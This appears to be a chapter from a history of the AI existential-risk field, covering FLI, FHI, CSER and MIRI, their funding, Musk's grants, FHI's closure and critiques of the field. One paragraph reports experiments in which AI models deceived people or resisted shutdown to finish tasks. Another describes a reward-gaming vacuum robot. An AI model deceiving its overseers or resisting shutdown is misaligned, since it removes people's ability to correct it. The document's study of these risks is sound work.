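Critics also doubted that an AI would have dangerous aims, whenever it arrived. Etzioni wrote that the pessimists had confused intelligence with autonomy, and that an AI would not start pursuing its own purposes, just as a calculator does not start making its own calculations. The psychologist Steven Pinker accused them of attributing "a parochial alpha-male psychology" to machines. He saw no reason why an intelligent machine should share the desire to dominate that evolution had given some male primates.

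MIRI was delighted with Pinker because he had accepted Bostrom's first step, that intelligence and goals are separate. If they are, intelligence does not guarantee good goals. A machine could also be dangerous without wanting to dominate anyone, as Price had argued using the example of gorillas. Russell argued more generally that a system that maximises one thing will often push everything its instructions leave out to an extreme.

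Etzioni's objection is better than Pinker's. The argument in *Superintelligence* applies to machines that pursue goals, and a calculator doesn't pursue any. But this distinction is less reassuring now than it was in 2014, because companies have found that customers want AI to carry out long tasks without supervision, and have deliberately built autonomous agents.

There is also some evidence for Bostrom's second step. In staged experiments since 2024, AI models have deceived people or resisted being switched off so that they could finish a task, although nobody had programmed a fear of death into them. These experiments show that the behaviour can occur, but some of the situations were contrived, and the results do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. Some of the old examples also look dated, because today's models learn from vast amounts of human writing and usually understand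 what people mean, unlike a machine with a single badly worded goal. The examples are still relevant, since the machine with the electrodes may know that its sponsor would object and go ahead anyway.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of the technology industry, thought the whole debate focused on the wrong danger. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), he argued that the danger lies in the "actuator", the part of a machine that acts on the physical world. If someone worked out how to print cheap assassination drones, it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sent them out, and society would have to control the drones in any case. He compared the fear of superintelligence to a religion, with its own end of days, and complained that talk of intelligent machines hid the work of real people, such as the translators who were not paid for the texts the programs used.

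Lanier was right that a society should control killer drones whoever is flying them. But it also matters who controls them, because the police can arrest teenagers but not a program that has copied itself to a thousand computers. MIRI answered that humans rule the planet because of their intelligence rather than their actuators. It also gave the example of automated trading software, which had nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, without any drones, faster than any human could react.

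Bostrom's third step is still the hardest to judge. AI helps write the software for its successors, much as Good expected, but the improvement has taken years. Several companies have stayed close to one another, and no machine has gained an unchallengeable lead. This is only weak evidence against a sudden jump, because Bostrom didn't expect one until machines could do most of the work of designing better machines.

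## The Future of Life Institute and the first large grants, 2014 to 2016

In May 2014, Hawking and his co-authors named four institutes working on the dangers of AI. The youngest, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), was about two months old and had not yet held a public event. Fourteen months later, it announced about $7 million in grants for research on AI safety. At that point CSER, which had been in the news since 2012, had still not hired its first postdoctoral researcher. FLI was initially interested in a broad range of powerful technologies, but all of these grants were for work on AI because that was what its main donor had offered to pay for.

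### An institute of volunteers

Five people founded FLI: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, a graduate student at Boston University; Viktoriya Krakovna, a graduate student at Harvard; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; and Jaan Tallinn, who had already co-founded CSER. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March 2014, while FLI's *Our history* gives May, the month of the public launch. In her slides on the existing groups, Krakovna proposed a hub on the American East Coast whose work would include advocacy and conferences as well as research.

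The actor Alan Alda chaired the launch, which took place in an MIT lecture hall on 24 May. Tegmark recorded in *FLI launch event @ MIT* (2014) that two of the five panellists were geneticists: George Church, who spoke about synthetic biology, and Ting Wu, who spoke about personal genetics. Andrew McAfee, a business researcher, discussed the wealth and inequality that automation might bring, and the physicist Frank Wilczek discussed near-term AI and autonomous weapons. Only Tallinn spoke about machines that might one day outthink people. No one was assigned nanotechnology, nuclear war or climate change. The institute's mission statement, reproduced in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), mentions neither AI nor extinction, only "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the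 future".

A university centre such as CSER or FHI has to satisfy grant reviewers and appointment panels before it can employ researchers. FLI employed almost nobody. Its board worked unpaid, and one of its busiest volunteers, Richard Mallah, went to nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops in 2015 while working full-time at a software company. According to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89 percent of it on AI research grants and none on fundraising. Its fame came from its scientific advisory board, whose members in 2017 included Hawking, Musk, Church, Stuart Russell and the actors Alda and Morgan Freeman.

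The all-volunteer model allowed FLI to act quickly and cheaply, but FLI had to rely on universities and other institutes for most of the research. Open Philanthropy, a funder that worked closely with FLI in 2015, considered the model "somewhat risky". It pointed out, for example, that nobody with professional public relations experience was handling the press when FLI awarded its grants.

### Three days in Puerto Rico

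FLI held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, and 79 people attended. It kept journalists out, whereas CSER had introduced itself with a press campaign. Participants could repeat what someone else had said only with that person's permission. Tallinn paid for the conference, and CSER helped to organise it.

The organising committee for the Puerto Rico conference included the three founders of DeepMind, as well as Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had led the sceptical Asilomar panel of 2009. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on jobs, on law, and on how and when someone might create human-level AI. At the last session on the Sunday, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks, and Yudkowsky and Vinge joined the panel. At least a dozen participants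 came from FHI, CSER or MIRI, whereas those at Asilomar had all been established AI researchers.

The discussions were private, so it is hard to tell how many people changed their minds. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended, thought the conference led many prominent people to take the issue more seriously. It was a sympathetic funder, which may have influenced its view, but what the participants did afterwards gives that view some support.

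### What the letter left out

Shortly after the conference, FLI published an open letter and attached a longer document on research priorities. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote the first drafts, according to the institute. By the end of 2015 the letter had about 8,600 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the full text of the open letter. The signatories observed that AI was progressing steadily and might help to end disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making it "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter refers to danger only in the phrase "potential pitfalls" and does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control.

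This made the letter easy to sign. Oren Etzioni, who had just been arguing against the pessimists, signed it, as did Yudkowsky and three leading researchers on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Their signatures are good evidence that leading AI researchers supported work on safety, but almost no evidence of how many feared for human survival.

The attached document, published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), was more explicit. It began with near-term problems such as unemployment, driverless cars and weapons. It distinguished verification, which means checking that a system meets its formal requirements, from validity, which means checking that those requirements don't produce unwanted behaviour. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible could empty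 its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt repeatedly. The robot would pass verification but fail on validity, because its engineers should have asked for a clean floor.

The second half concerns AI that might surpass people at most mental tasks. Russell and colleagues took up Bostrom's point about machines that avoid being switched off, and wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or correction. They also proposed studying superintelligence and the intelligence explosion, quoting the Asilomar panel's scepticism but also Horvitz's plan for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, which included the possibility that superintelligent systems could threaten humanity. They argued for a modest investment by comparing it to home insurance, much as Tallinn had used seat belts.

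Anyone who read both documents knew what the organisers were worried about, but the short letter was easier to read and report. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was by then running CSER, explained the letter in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He too began with jobs, legal liability and weapons, and wrote that human-level AI was at least decades away, and "possibly even centuries". This caution was probably deliberate after the *Terminator* headlines of 2012, and it won support that a warning about extinction would have lost.

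### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January 2015 Musk promised FLI $10 million. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement that Siegel reprinted in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). "I agree with them." But he had been warning about AI in public for months, so the letter can hardly have been his only reason. The headline of the Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) described his purpose in terms the letter had avoided.

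FLI set aside $6 million for a first round of grants and called for proposals a week after the announcement. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) was blunter than the letter, listing among the concerns about AI "humans being replaced on the job market and perhaps altogether". Applicants had to show that their work would make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its current abilities. It also wanted the most good per dollar, so it was willing to fund a project that was unlikely to succeed if success would be important enough. It did not want to replace ordinary science funding, and warned that a good candidate for a government grant would generally be a poor candidate for an FLI grant.

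Researchers sent in short proposals by 1 March, and the most promising applicants wrote full ones by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, and a panel ranked them in late June. Almost 300 applicants had asked for a total of $105 million. FLI could afford only about a fifteenth of that, and about one in eight applicants got a grant.

The list of 37 winners came out on 1 July, the week of a new *Terminator* film. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Tegmark as saying that the trouble with the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Individual awards ranged from $20,000 to $1.5 million. FLI has given the total as both $7.1 million and $6.5 million, while the awards listed in its annual report add up to about $6.7 million.

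| Lead researcher | Institution | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Oxford | A centre for AI strategy and policy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Giving machines human values | $342,727 |
| Francesca Rossi | Padua | Safety and ethics in collective decisions | $275,000 |
| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Manuela Veloso | Carnegie Mellon | AI that explains its decisions | $200,000 |
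| Michael Wellman | Michigan | Threats from AI to the financial system | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff | Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Michael Webb | Stanford | The economic transition to AI | $76,318 |

Judging by the titles, about 60 percent of the money went to computer science, a little more than the half FLI had expected. Much of this research was about machines that follow instructions too literally. Long Ouyang, for example, studied programs that write other programs from a user's description. Someone who asks such a program for a word beginning with "a" may get just "a", which is correct but useless. Three other projects looked for ways for a machine to work out what people want by watching what they do.

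The grant winners disagreed on how to make AI safe. MIRI's team wanted mathematical foundations for machines that would accept correction. Ramana Kumar, at Cambridge, worked on the related problem of how a machine that rewrites itself can trust its new version, given that a system of logic can't prove its own consistency. IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, dismissed such proofs as unrealistic and proposed that a machine make small, reversible changes to itself and keep only those that worked well in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* summarizes all these projects. Funding rival approaches was sensible because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like.

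Seth Baum of GCRI received $100,000 to study how people might build superintelligence, using fault trees, a method he had already applied to accidental nuclear war. His grant, the one to Bostrom's centre and a few smaller awards gave existing risk research units about a third of the money.

Russell and Rossi won the two largest of the 32 project grants, and both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. There were so few people to choose from that the same ones advised the institute, wrote its research priorities and applied for its money. The overlap doesn't show favouritism, since both were leading researchers who would have been strong candidates anywhere, and Open Philanthropy found the panel's decisions fair.

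### How well did it work?

Under the terms of Musk's donation, FLI had to spend his $6 million evenly over three years. A one-year project used up some of the first year's money and left a gap in later years' spending that was hard to fill. Open Philanthropy thought that too many good proposals would go unfunded, so it added $1,186,000 and persuaded many applicants to stretch shorter projects over a longer period.

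Open Philanthropy also objected to the size of the grants. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some applicants wondered whether so little money was worth the effort, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the neural network methods behind most of the recent progress in AI.

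About a year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. By FLI's count, grant holders had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The reviewers thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that nine others were promising and would probably not have happened without the grants. They had also become more worried that researchers might relabel work they already planned to do as AI safety, which FLI's rules were meant to prevent.

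These were mostly rough impressions, and the reviewers were not independent. Dewey had helped draft the letter and run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, where he helped assess the grants. Even so, 13 good projects out of 37 is a believable result for a new subject. In a sign of influence on government, an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and he then pressed for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for research.

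### New centres

Bostrom's $1.5 million grant, worth about £1 million, paid for a joint centre between FHI and CSER to study the long-term effects of AI and how governments might respond. The University of Oxford expected the grant to make FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). Sandberg puts FHI's share of the round at $1.8 million, evidently counting the whole joint grant and two smaller ones to Oxford researchers.

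FHI also won €2 million from the European Research Council to study how people should make decisions when they know very little about the risks. The council had turned down FHI and CSER's joint 2013 application. Sandberg links FHI's better fortunes to the success of *Superintelligence*, and the bestseller probably helped make the subject look less eccentric to funders.

Two more centres opened in 2016. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, based at Cambridge with FHI as a partner, started with a £10 million grant, more than twice the total of FLI's first round. At Berkeley, Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which extended the research on machines and human values for which he had won his FLI grant. Stanford's broader One Hundred Year Study, which Horvitz had set out in 2014, was to follow AI's effects on society over several generations, with loss of control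 as one topic among many.

All three put AI first and had well-known AI researchers among their leaders or members, whereas none of CSER's founders had come from AI research.

### Effective altruism and a few donors

Effective altruists look for where an extra dollar will do the most good, so they tend to favour problems that are large, solvable and neglected. AI safety seemed to fit, at least if Bostrom was right about the stakes. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that FHI and MIRI did nearly all AI safety work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. Spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and doubled again to about $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some programme on the subject. Though rough, these figures show how much difference one rich donor could make to the field's funding.

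Open Philanthropy, created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, came out of this movement. In March 2015 it made AI a priority within its work on global catastrophic risks. It intended its grant to FLI to build a field as well as pay for projects, reasoning that talented academics who applied and got no funding might lose interest in AI safety for good.

Musk provided about five-sixths of the money for the first round of grants in 2015, and the movement contributed more people and judgement than money. Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage; 10 advanced, and four of those won grants. Eight of the 37 grants went to people or groups within the movement, and Open Philanthropy thought they were somewhat likely to have done similar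 work without the grants. One recipient, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism, planned to calculate which kinds of AI safety research should be funded first.

FLI received 103 donations in 2015, but only four donors gave $5,000 or more. Tallinn had helped found and fund both FLI and CSER, and Musk advised both. Depending on so few people was risky because any of them could lose interest, and it meant that their opinions decided which dangers received attention. FHI had been in a similar position for years. According to Sandberg, 60 percent of its money between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School and 20 percent from the insurance company Amlin, which wanted to know whether insurers were all relying on the same faulty models of catastrophe.

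The university centres were becoming less dependent on technology entrepreneurs. Their funders included the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton foundation that supported CSER, none of which had an obvious connection with effective altruism or Silicon Valley. Small projects had fewer alternatives to such donors. Katja Grace reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Both institutes relied on donations themselves.

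### Nothing for biology

None of the 37 grants funded work on biotechnology or nanotechnology. FLI's annual report mentions early contacts with biotechnology researchers and the hope of a similar grant programme for them, but does not mention nanotechnology.

The plans for 2016 were not much broader. FLI budgeted about $150,000 for news and communications, at least $150,000 for another AI conference, and about $100,000 for a campaign to discourage investment in nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute general support*, which explains a further grant of $100,000, does not list biotechnology among the major planned activities. Open Philanthropy doubted whether FLI's success with AI would carry over to other dangers. FLI had been good at bringing attention and credibility to a subject that lacked both, but nuclear weapons had been well known since 1945. Engineered viruses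 had also received some attention, since experts on infectious disease had already won a pause in US government funding for the riskiest flu experiments.

Other institutes kept a somewhat broader focus. FHI set up a biosafety team as its income grew, and CSER's Templeton grant was for extreme technological risks in general. But *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* describes a network of existential risk groups that in practice worked almost entirely on AI. Organisations working on other dangers existed but were not connected in the same way.

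Musk gave $10 million for AI because AI worried him. Nobody had compared it with biotechnology and concluded that biotechnology should get nothing, so the division of money is not a measure of the danger. Even the estimates from the 2008 Oxford survey, taken at face value, would justify giving AI a larger share than engineered pandemics, but not all of the money.

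## The research units from 2017 to 2026

FHI spent its first decade short of money for the research it most wanted to do. Open Philanthropy then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was the largest donation Oxford's philosophy faculty had ever received. When FHI closed in 2024, much of that grant was still unspent, according to Sandberg, so a shortage of funds can't explain the closure.

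### Forty people and a hiring freeze

FHI used its new income to expand. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to study AI governance, or how governments and companies should manage AI. This matters because a safe design is of little use if developers don't adopt it. Dafoe's group became FHI's largest team. In 2018 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt began a programme that gave promising young researchers two years at the institute.

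Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, more than three times as many as in 2014. They worked on short contracts, and only about 30 percent received an offer to stay on. Sandberg defends this policy as the only way to take a chance on unusual people, since the university almost never dismissed anyone.

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds. That year, FHI's researchers were advising several governments on Covid-19, and their forecasting website had 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world and had an offer of philanthropic money. But he needed outside software engineers, and the university found the grant too difficult to administer, as Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

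Dafoe's group left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk back to its 2017 size. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, a researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university technician told him to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

### Why Oxford closed it

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy" in a statement quoted in The Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. He also complained of pressure to conform, since FHI belonged to a philosophy faculty although most of its researchers were no longer philosophers. An FHI administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing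 308 emails. It took that many to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

Some former colleagues put more of the blame on FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there before running CSER, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of its offences were minor. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to pay the bills for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel.

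Cotton-Barratt made a more serious complaint when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who had put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year. FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, a move that was badly received.

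Oxford has said very little about FHI's closure. In its first statement, reproduced in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* (2024), the university called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers, but gave no reason. In a later statement, it added only that it regularly considers how best to organise its research. According to Bostrom, the university told him that it did not have the capacity to manage FHI.

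Many people suspected that the real reason for the closure was a scandal. In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996 to an online transhumanist group, along with an apology. The email contained a racial slur and the claim that black people were less intelligent than white people. Émile Torres, a former supporter of the movement who had become one of its harshest critics, had found the email, and Bostrom knew it was about to come out. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

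The dates mostly support this, since the hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public. In the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone consulted in an earlier review of FHI's position at Oxford said the relationship was "already highly dysfunctional" before the controversy. But the suspension probably made a rescue harder. FHI's staff had discussed moving to the physics department or leaving Oxford. Bostrom was forbidden to contact them for seven months, and staff told Ough that the university would not discuss the institute's future with anyone but its director.

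Both explanations for the quarrel are probably partly right. Most of the evidence comes from FHI's side, because the head of the faculty declined to speak to Ough, so FHI's admissions are more persuasive than its complaints. Sandberg concedes that the institute neglected university politics and several times misjudged how other people would take its messages. Bureaucracy alone also doesn't explain why the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional group in the same faculty that studied some of the same questions, outlasted FHI.

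### CSER looks for permanence

CSER, by contrast, got on well enough with its university but struggled to pay for a director. In 2023 it hired Matthew Connelly as director with the help of a $1 million grant to Cambridge from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). According to FLI's description of the grant, *University of Cambridge*, the money let CSER offer a full five-year post. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded both CSER and FLI.

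Connelly left for Columbia University after about a year and a half. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's advertisement for his successor, *Director (Fixed term)*, offered a one-year post at first, to allow time to make the case for a permanent one. S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who studies nuclear war, took over in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*.

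The centre has since received a multi-million-dollar endowment for a professorship of global risk. The donor, Carl Feinberg, made his fortune in software for financial markets and is a friend of Martin Rees. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees calls the gift a step towards making CSER "a permanent feature of the University". The centre still depends heavily on its founders' friends, as it did in 2012, but the endowed chair will remain after those friendships end.

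Its other funders support quite different work. The Grantham Foundation is funding research on environmental catastrophes until September 2028, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) describes a national project to give civil servants better access to research, and UKRI, Britain's public research funder, supports CSER's part in it. CSER also teaches on a master's course in global risk and resilience, and in 2026 it was recruiting another assistant professor, as the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* shows. FHI had prided itself on sparing its researchers from teaching, but teaching gives a university a reason to keep a centre when the grants run out.

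AI dominated CSER's announcement in 2012, but in the spring of 2026 the centre was publicising a free textbook and online course about nuclear weapons. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae argues that a new arms race has begun when many of the people who understood the last one have died or retired. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight that year, the closest ever. Amadae also argues that AI could make nuclear war more likely, because a leader with about 15 minutes to respond to an attack might defer to a computer, and some AI systems tend to favour rapid escalation.

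### FLI turns to campaigning

FLI has changed more than CSER. In 2015 DeepMind's founders helped organise its conference, and its open letter was mild enough for sceptics to sign. Its second large conference, held at Asilomar in January 2017, produced a set of AI principles that California's legislature endorsed in 2018.

The Future of Life Institute was already campaigning in some of its other early projects. It says that it gathered 3,700 scientists in support of the 2017 United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons. That year it also released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones, which it says has had more than 100 million views.

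FLI broke with the AI companies in March 2023, a couple of weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading companies did.

By then FLI could annoy them without risking its funding. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who invented the cryptocurrency Ether, had given it a very large unconditional donation, part of which serves as an endowment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, it accepts nothing from governments or AI companies. Its list of unacceptable donors includes Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, although Musk paid for its first round of grants. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015 and sixteen times as much in 2025.

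| FLI spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | $8.3 million | $26.7 million |
| Staff | $3.4 million | $5.0 million |
| Contractors and professional fees | $2.2 million | $6.5 million |
| Media and outreach | $1.9 million | $5.8 million |
| Events and travel | $0.9 million | $1.7 million |
| Office and other | $0.3 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | $17 million | $46.2 million |

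The amounts for 2024 are approximate, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published only rounded percentages for that year. Spending on media and outreach tripled, but so did grants, and the share going to media barely rose. The accounts don't separate grants for research from grants for campaigning, so they don't show how far FLI has moved from funding research to funding campaigns.

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, beginning in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, wrote that FLI "could spend up to $8 million" on it. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, omitted the "up to" and called it an "$8 million advertising blitz". The following month FLI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*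 (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the film actors' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Few of these groups had worked on human extinction, but they share FLI's wish to keep people in charge of AI, whether their main concern is jobs, children or faith.

Two founders of the Future of Life Institute still run it, Max Tegmark as chair and Anthony Aguirre as chief executive. The slogan on its home page is now "Fighting for a human future", and it regularly publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September 2026, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words in *Statement* but said that the situation required "practical solutions".

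This is a reasonable strategy for an organisation that wants laws passed, since legislators listen to teachers and churches more than to physicists. But it makes FLI a party to the dispute. A company that gets a poor grade in FLI's index can point out that FLI also pays for advertisements against the industry. FLI refuses the industry's money, which protects it from the suspicion that it favours the industry.

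### MIRI and GCRI

MIRI turned to campaigning because its research had disappointed its leaders. It had started a new line of technical work in 2017 and kept most of it secret. At the end of 2020 its leaders announced that this work had largely failed. In January 2024 they made policy their first priority, public communication their second and research their third. By then Malo Bourgon was chief executive, Nate Soares was president and Yudkowsky chaired the board.

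In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A small team at MIRI works on how countries could check that others were keeping to an agreement to halt, for example by monitoring large collections of AI chips. That December MIRI held its first fundraising campaign in six years, aiming to raise $6 million. For most of its history, MIRI had wanted to work out how to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one, but it now thinks there isn't time and wants everyone to stop developing superintelligence.

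GCRI never had a donor like Buterin or a university behind it, and it remained a small think tank under Seth Baum. In a 2020 survey, which is among its most useful work, GCRI counted 72 projects around the world trying to build AI with the breadth of human ability. Most were small and little known, which matters to anyone designing a rule to cover them all. GCRI's other founder, Tony Barrett, went on to lead work at Berkeley on risk-management standards for general-purpose AI.

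### Counting the papers

In 2020 Gorm Shackelford and colleagues, several of them at CSER, described a self-updating bibliography of existential risk. They had asked 51 people to read 10,001 abstracts and mark the relevant ones. A program trained on these decisions then picked out papers likely to be relevant from each month's new publications. This method can find a useful paper that never mentions extinction. It is less suitable for measuring the field's growth, because the result depends on what the readers considered relevant.

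Jehn and colleagues used a stricter test in their 2025 study. They searched OpenAlex, a free database of academic work, for documents that mentioned existential or global catastrophic risk. They then grouped the documents by shared references, since papers that cite many of the same works are probably about similar things even if they use different words. Some of the ten resulting groups matched familiar dangers, such as AI, climate change and pandemics, while others dealt with topics such as food supply or the ideas behind the field.

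After 2010, published research on human extinction grew much faster than science as a whole, but the total was still small enough for one busy journal to publish. Most of the work came from the United States and Britain, and a small group of authors wrote a large part of it. Male authors greatly outnumbered female authors.

Like Bostrom's dung beetle comparison, such a search misses work that never uses the field's terms. But it does show how few people have shaped the field's ideas, as the field's critics had already complained.

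### Criticism from inside

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*. They accepted that human extinction deserved study, but criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach" in the work of Bostrom and other leading authors. By this they meant a mixture of transhumanism, concern for vast numbers of future people and faith in technology.

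They objected first that Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends on a view of humanity's potential. They wanted to separate the question of what might kill everyone from the question of which future would be best.

They also thought the field had ignored what other disciplines know about disasters. Its researchers usually listed hazards such as AI, viruses and asteroids and tried to estimate the probability of each. Specialists in natural disasters study vulnerability as closely as hazards. The same volcanic eruption might cause a famine if the world's grain stocks were low, but only a price rise if they were full. A list of hazards leaves out this difference and makes it easy to overlook cheap precautions that would help in many disasters.

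Cremer and Kemp's third complaint was that a small, unrepresentative group was advising governments on risks to everyone, and that some of its proposals, such as much wider surveillance, were themselves dangerous. They wanted ordinary citizens to have a say in which risks were acceptable.

Cremer added in an online post that senior colleagues had privately worried that they would lose grants from effective altruist donors if they criticised the field's central figures. She and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. The fear does some damage even if it is unfounded, because researchers who share it will keep their doubts to themselves.

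Defenders can fairly reply that the field was never this uniform. GCRI had long studied how one disaster could worsen another, and Bostrom himself had listed reasons to prevent extinction that did not depend on counting future lives. Donors also paid for work that public funders had turned down, including work at CSER.

Sandberg makes the most direct case for donors, writing that unrestricted money from a foundation "aligned with FHI's mission" left researchers free to do what they thought most important. This was a gain for people who had once had to study human enhancement to get funding. But it also shows the problem that worried Cremer and Kemp, since a researcher who disagreed with the mission would have had no such foundation to turn to. More donors with different interests would help, and CSER has made some progress towards finding them.

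### An argument about ancestry

In 2024, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, and Émile Torres published a more hostile criticism, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argued that these movements share members, donors and ideals, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the race to build human-level AI and the fear that it will kill everyone both come from this tradition, whose followers dream of replacing ordinary people with something better.

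Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky had all belonged to the same transhumanist community, and people who had taken its ideas seriously founded or funded several AI companies. Bostrom's email also came from that community, and Torres and others cited the email as evidence for their case.

The sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist on the political left, and Eli Sennesh had already replied to an earlier version of the argument in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory because it treats groups with very different politics as parts of a single plot. Effective altruists who buy bed nets have little in common with cosmists who want to settle space. Many people also developed similar fears for other reasons. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had spent their careers on neural networks, became alarmed after seeing how quickly the technology was improving.

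The origin of an idea also can't show whether it is true. Whether a machine could escape human control doesn't depend on what its first critics believed about genetics. Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument when they ask whose idea of a good future these institutions promote, and on this they agree with Cremer and Kemp.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Gebru and others have also argued that warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, exploited workers and false information. They made this objection to FLI's pause letter in 2023, and *Nature* made a similar argument in an editorial that June. The charge is plausible because newspaper space and politicians' time are limited.

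Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of it in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, published in 2025. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

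The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. If people had only a fixed amount of attention to divide between the two, their worry about present harms should have fallen. People in every group were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

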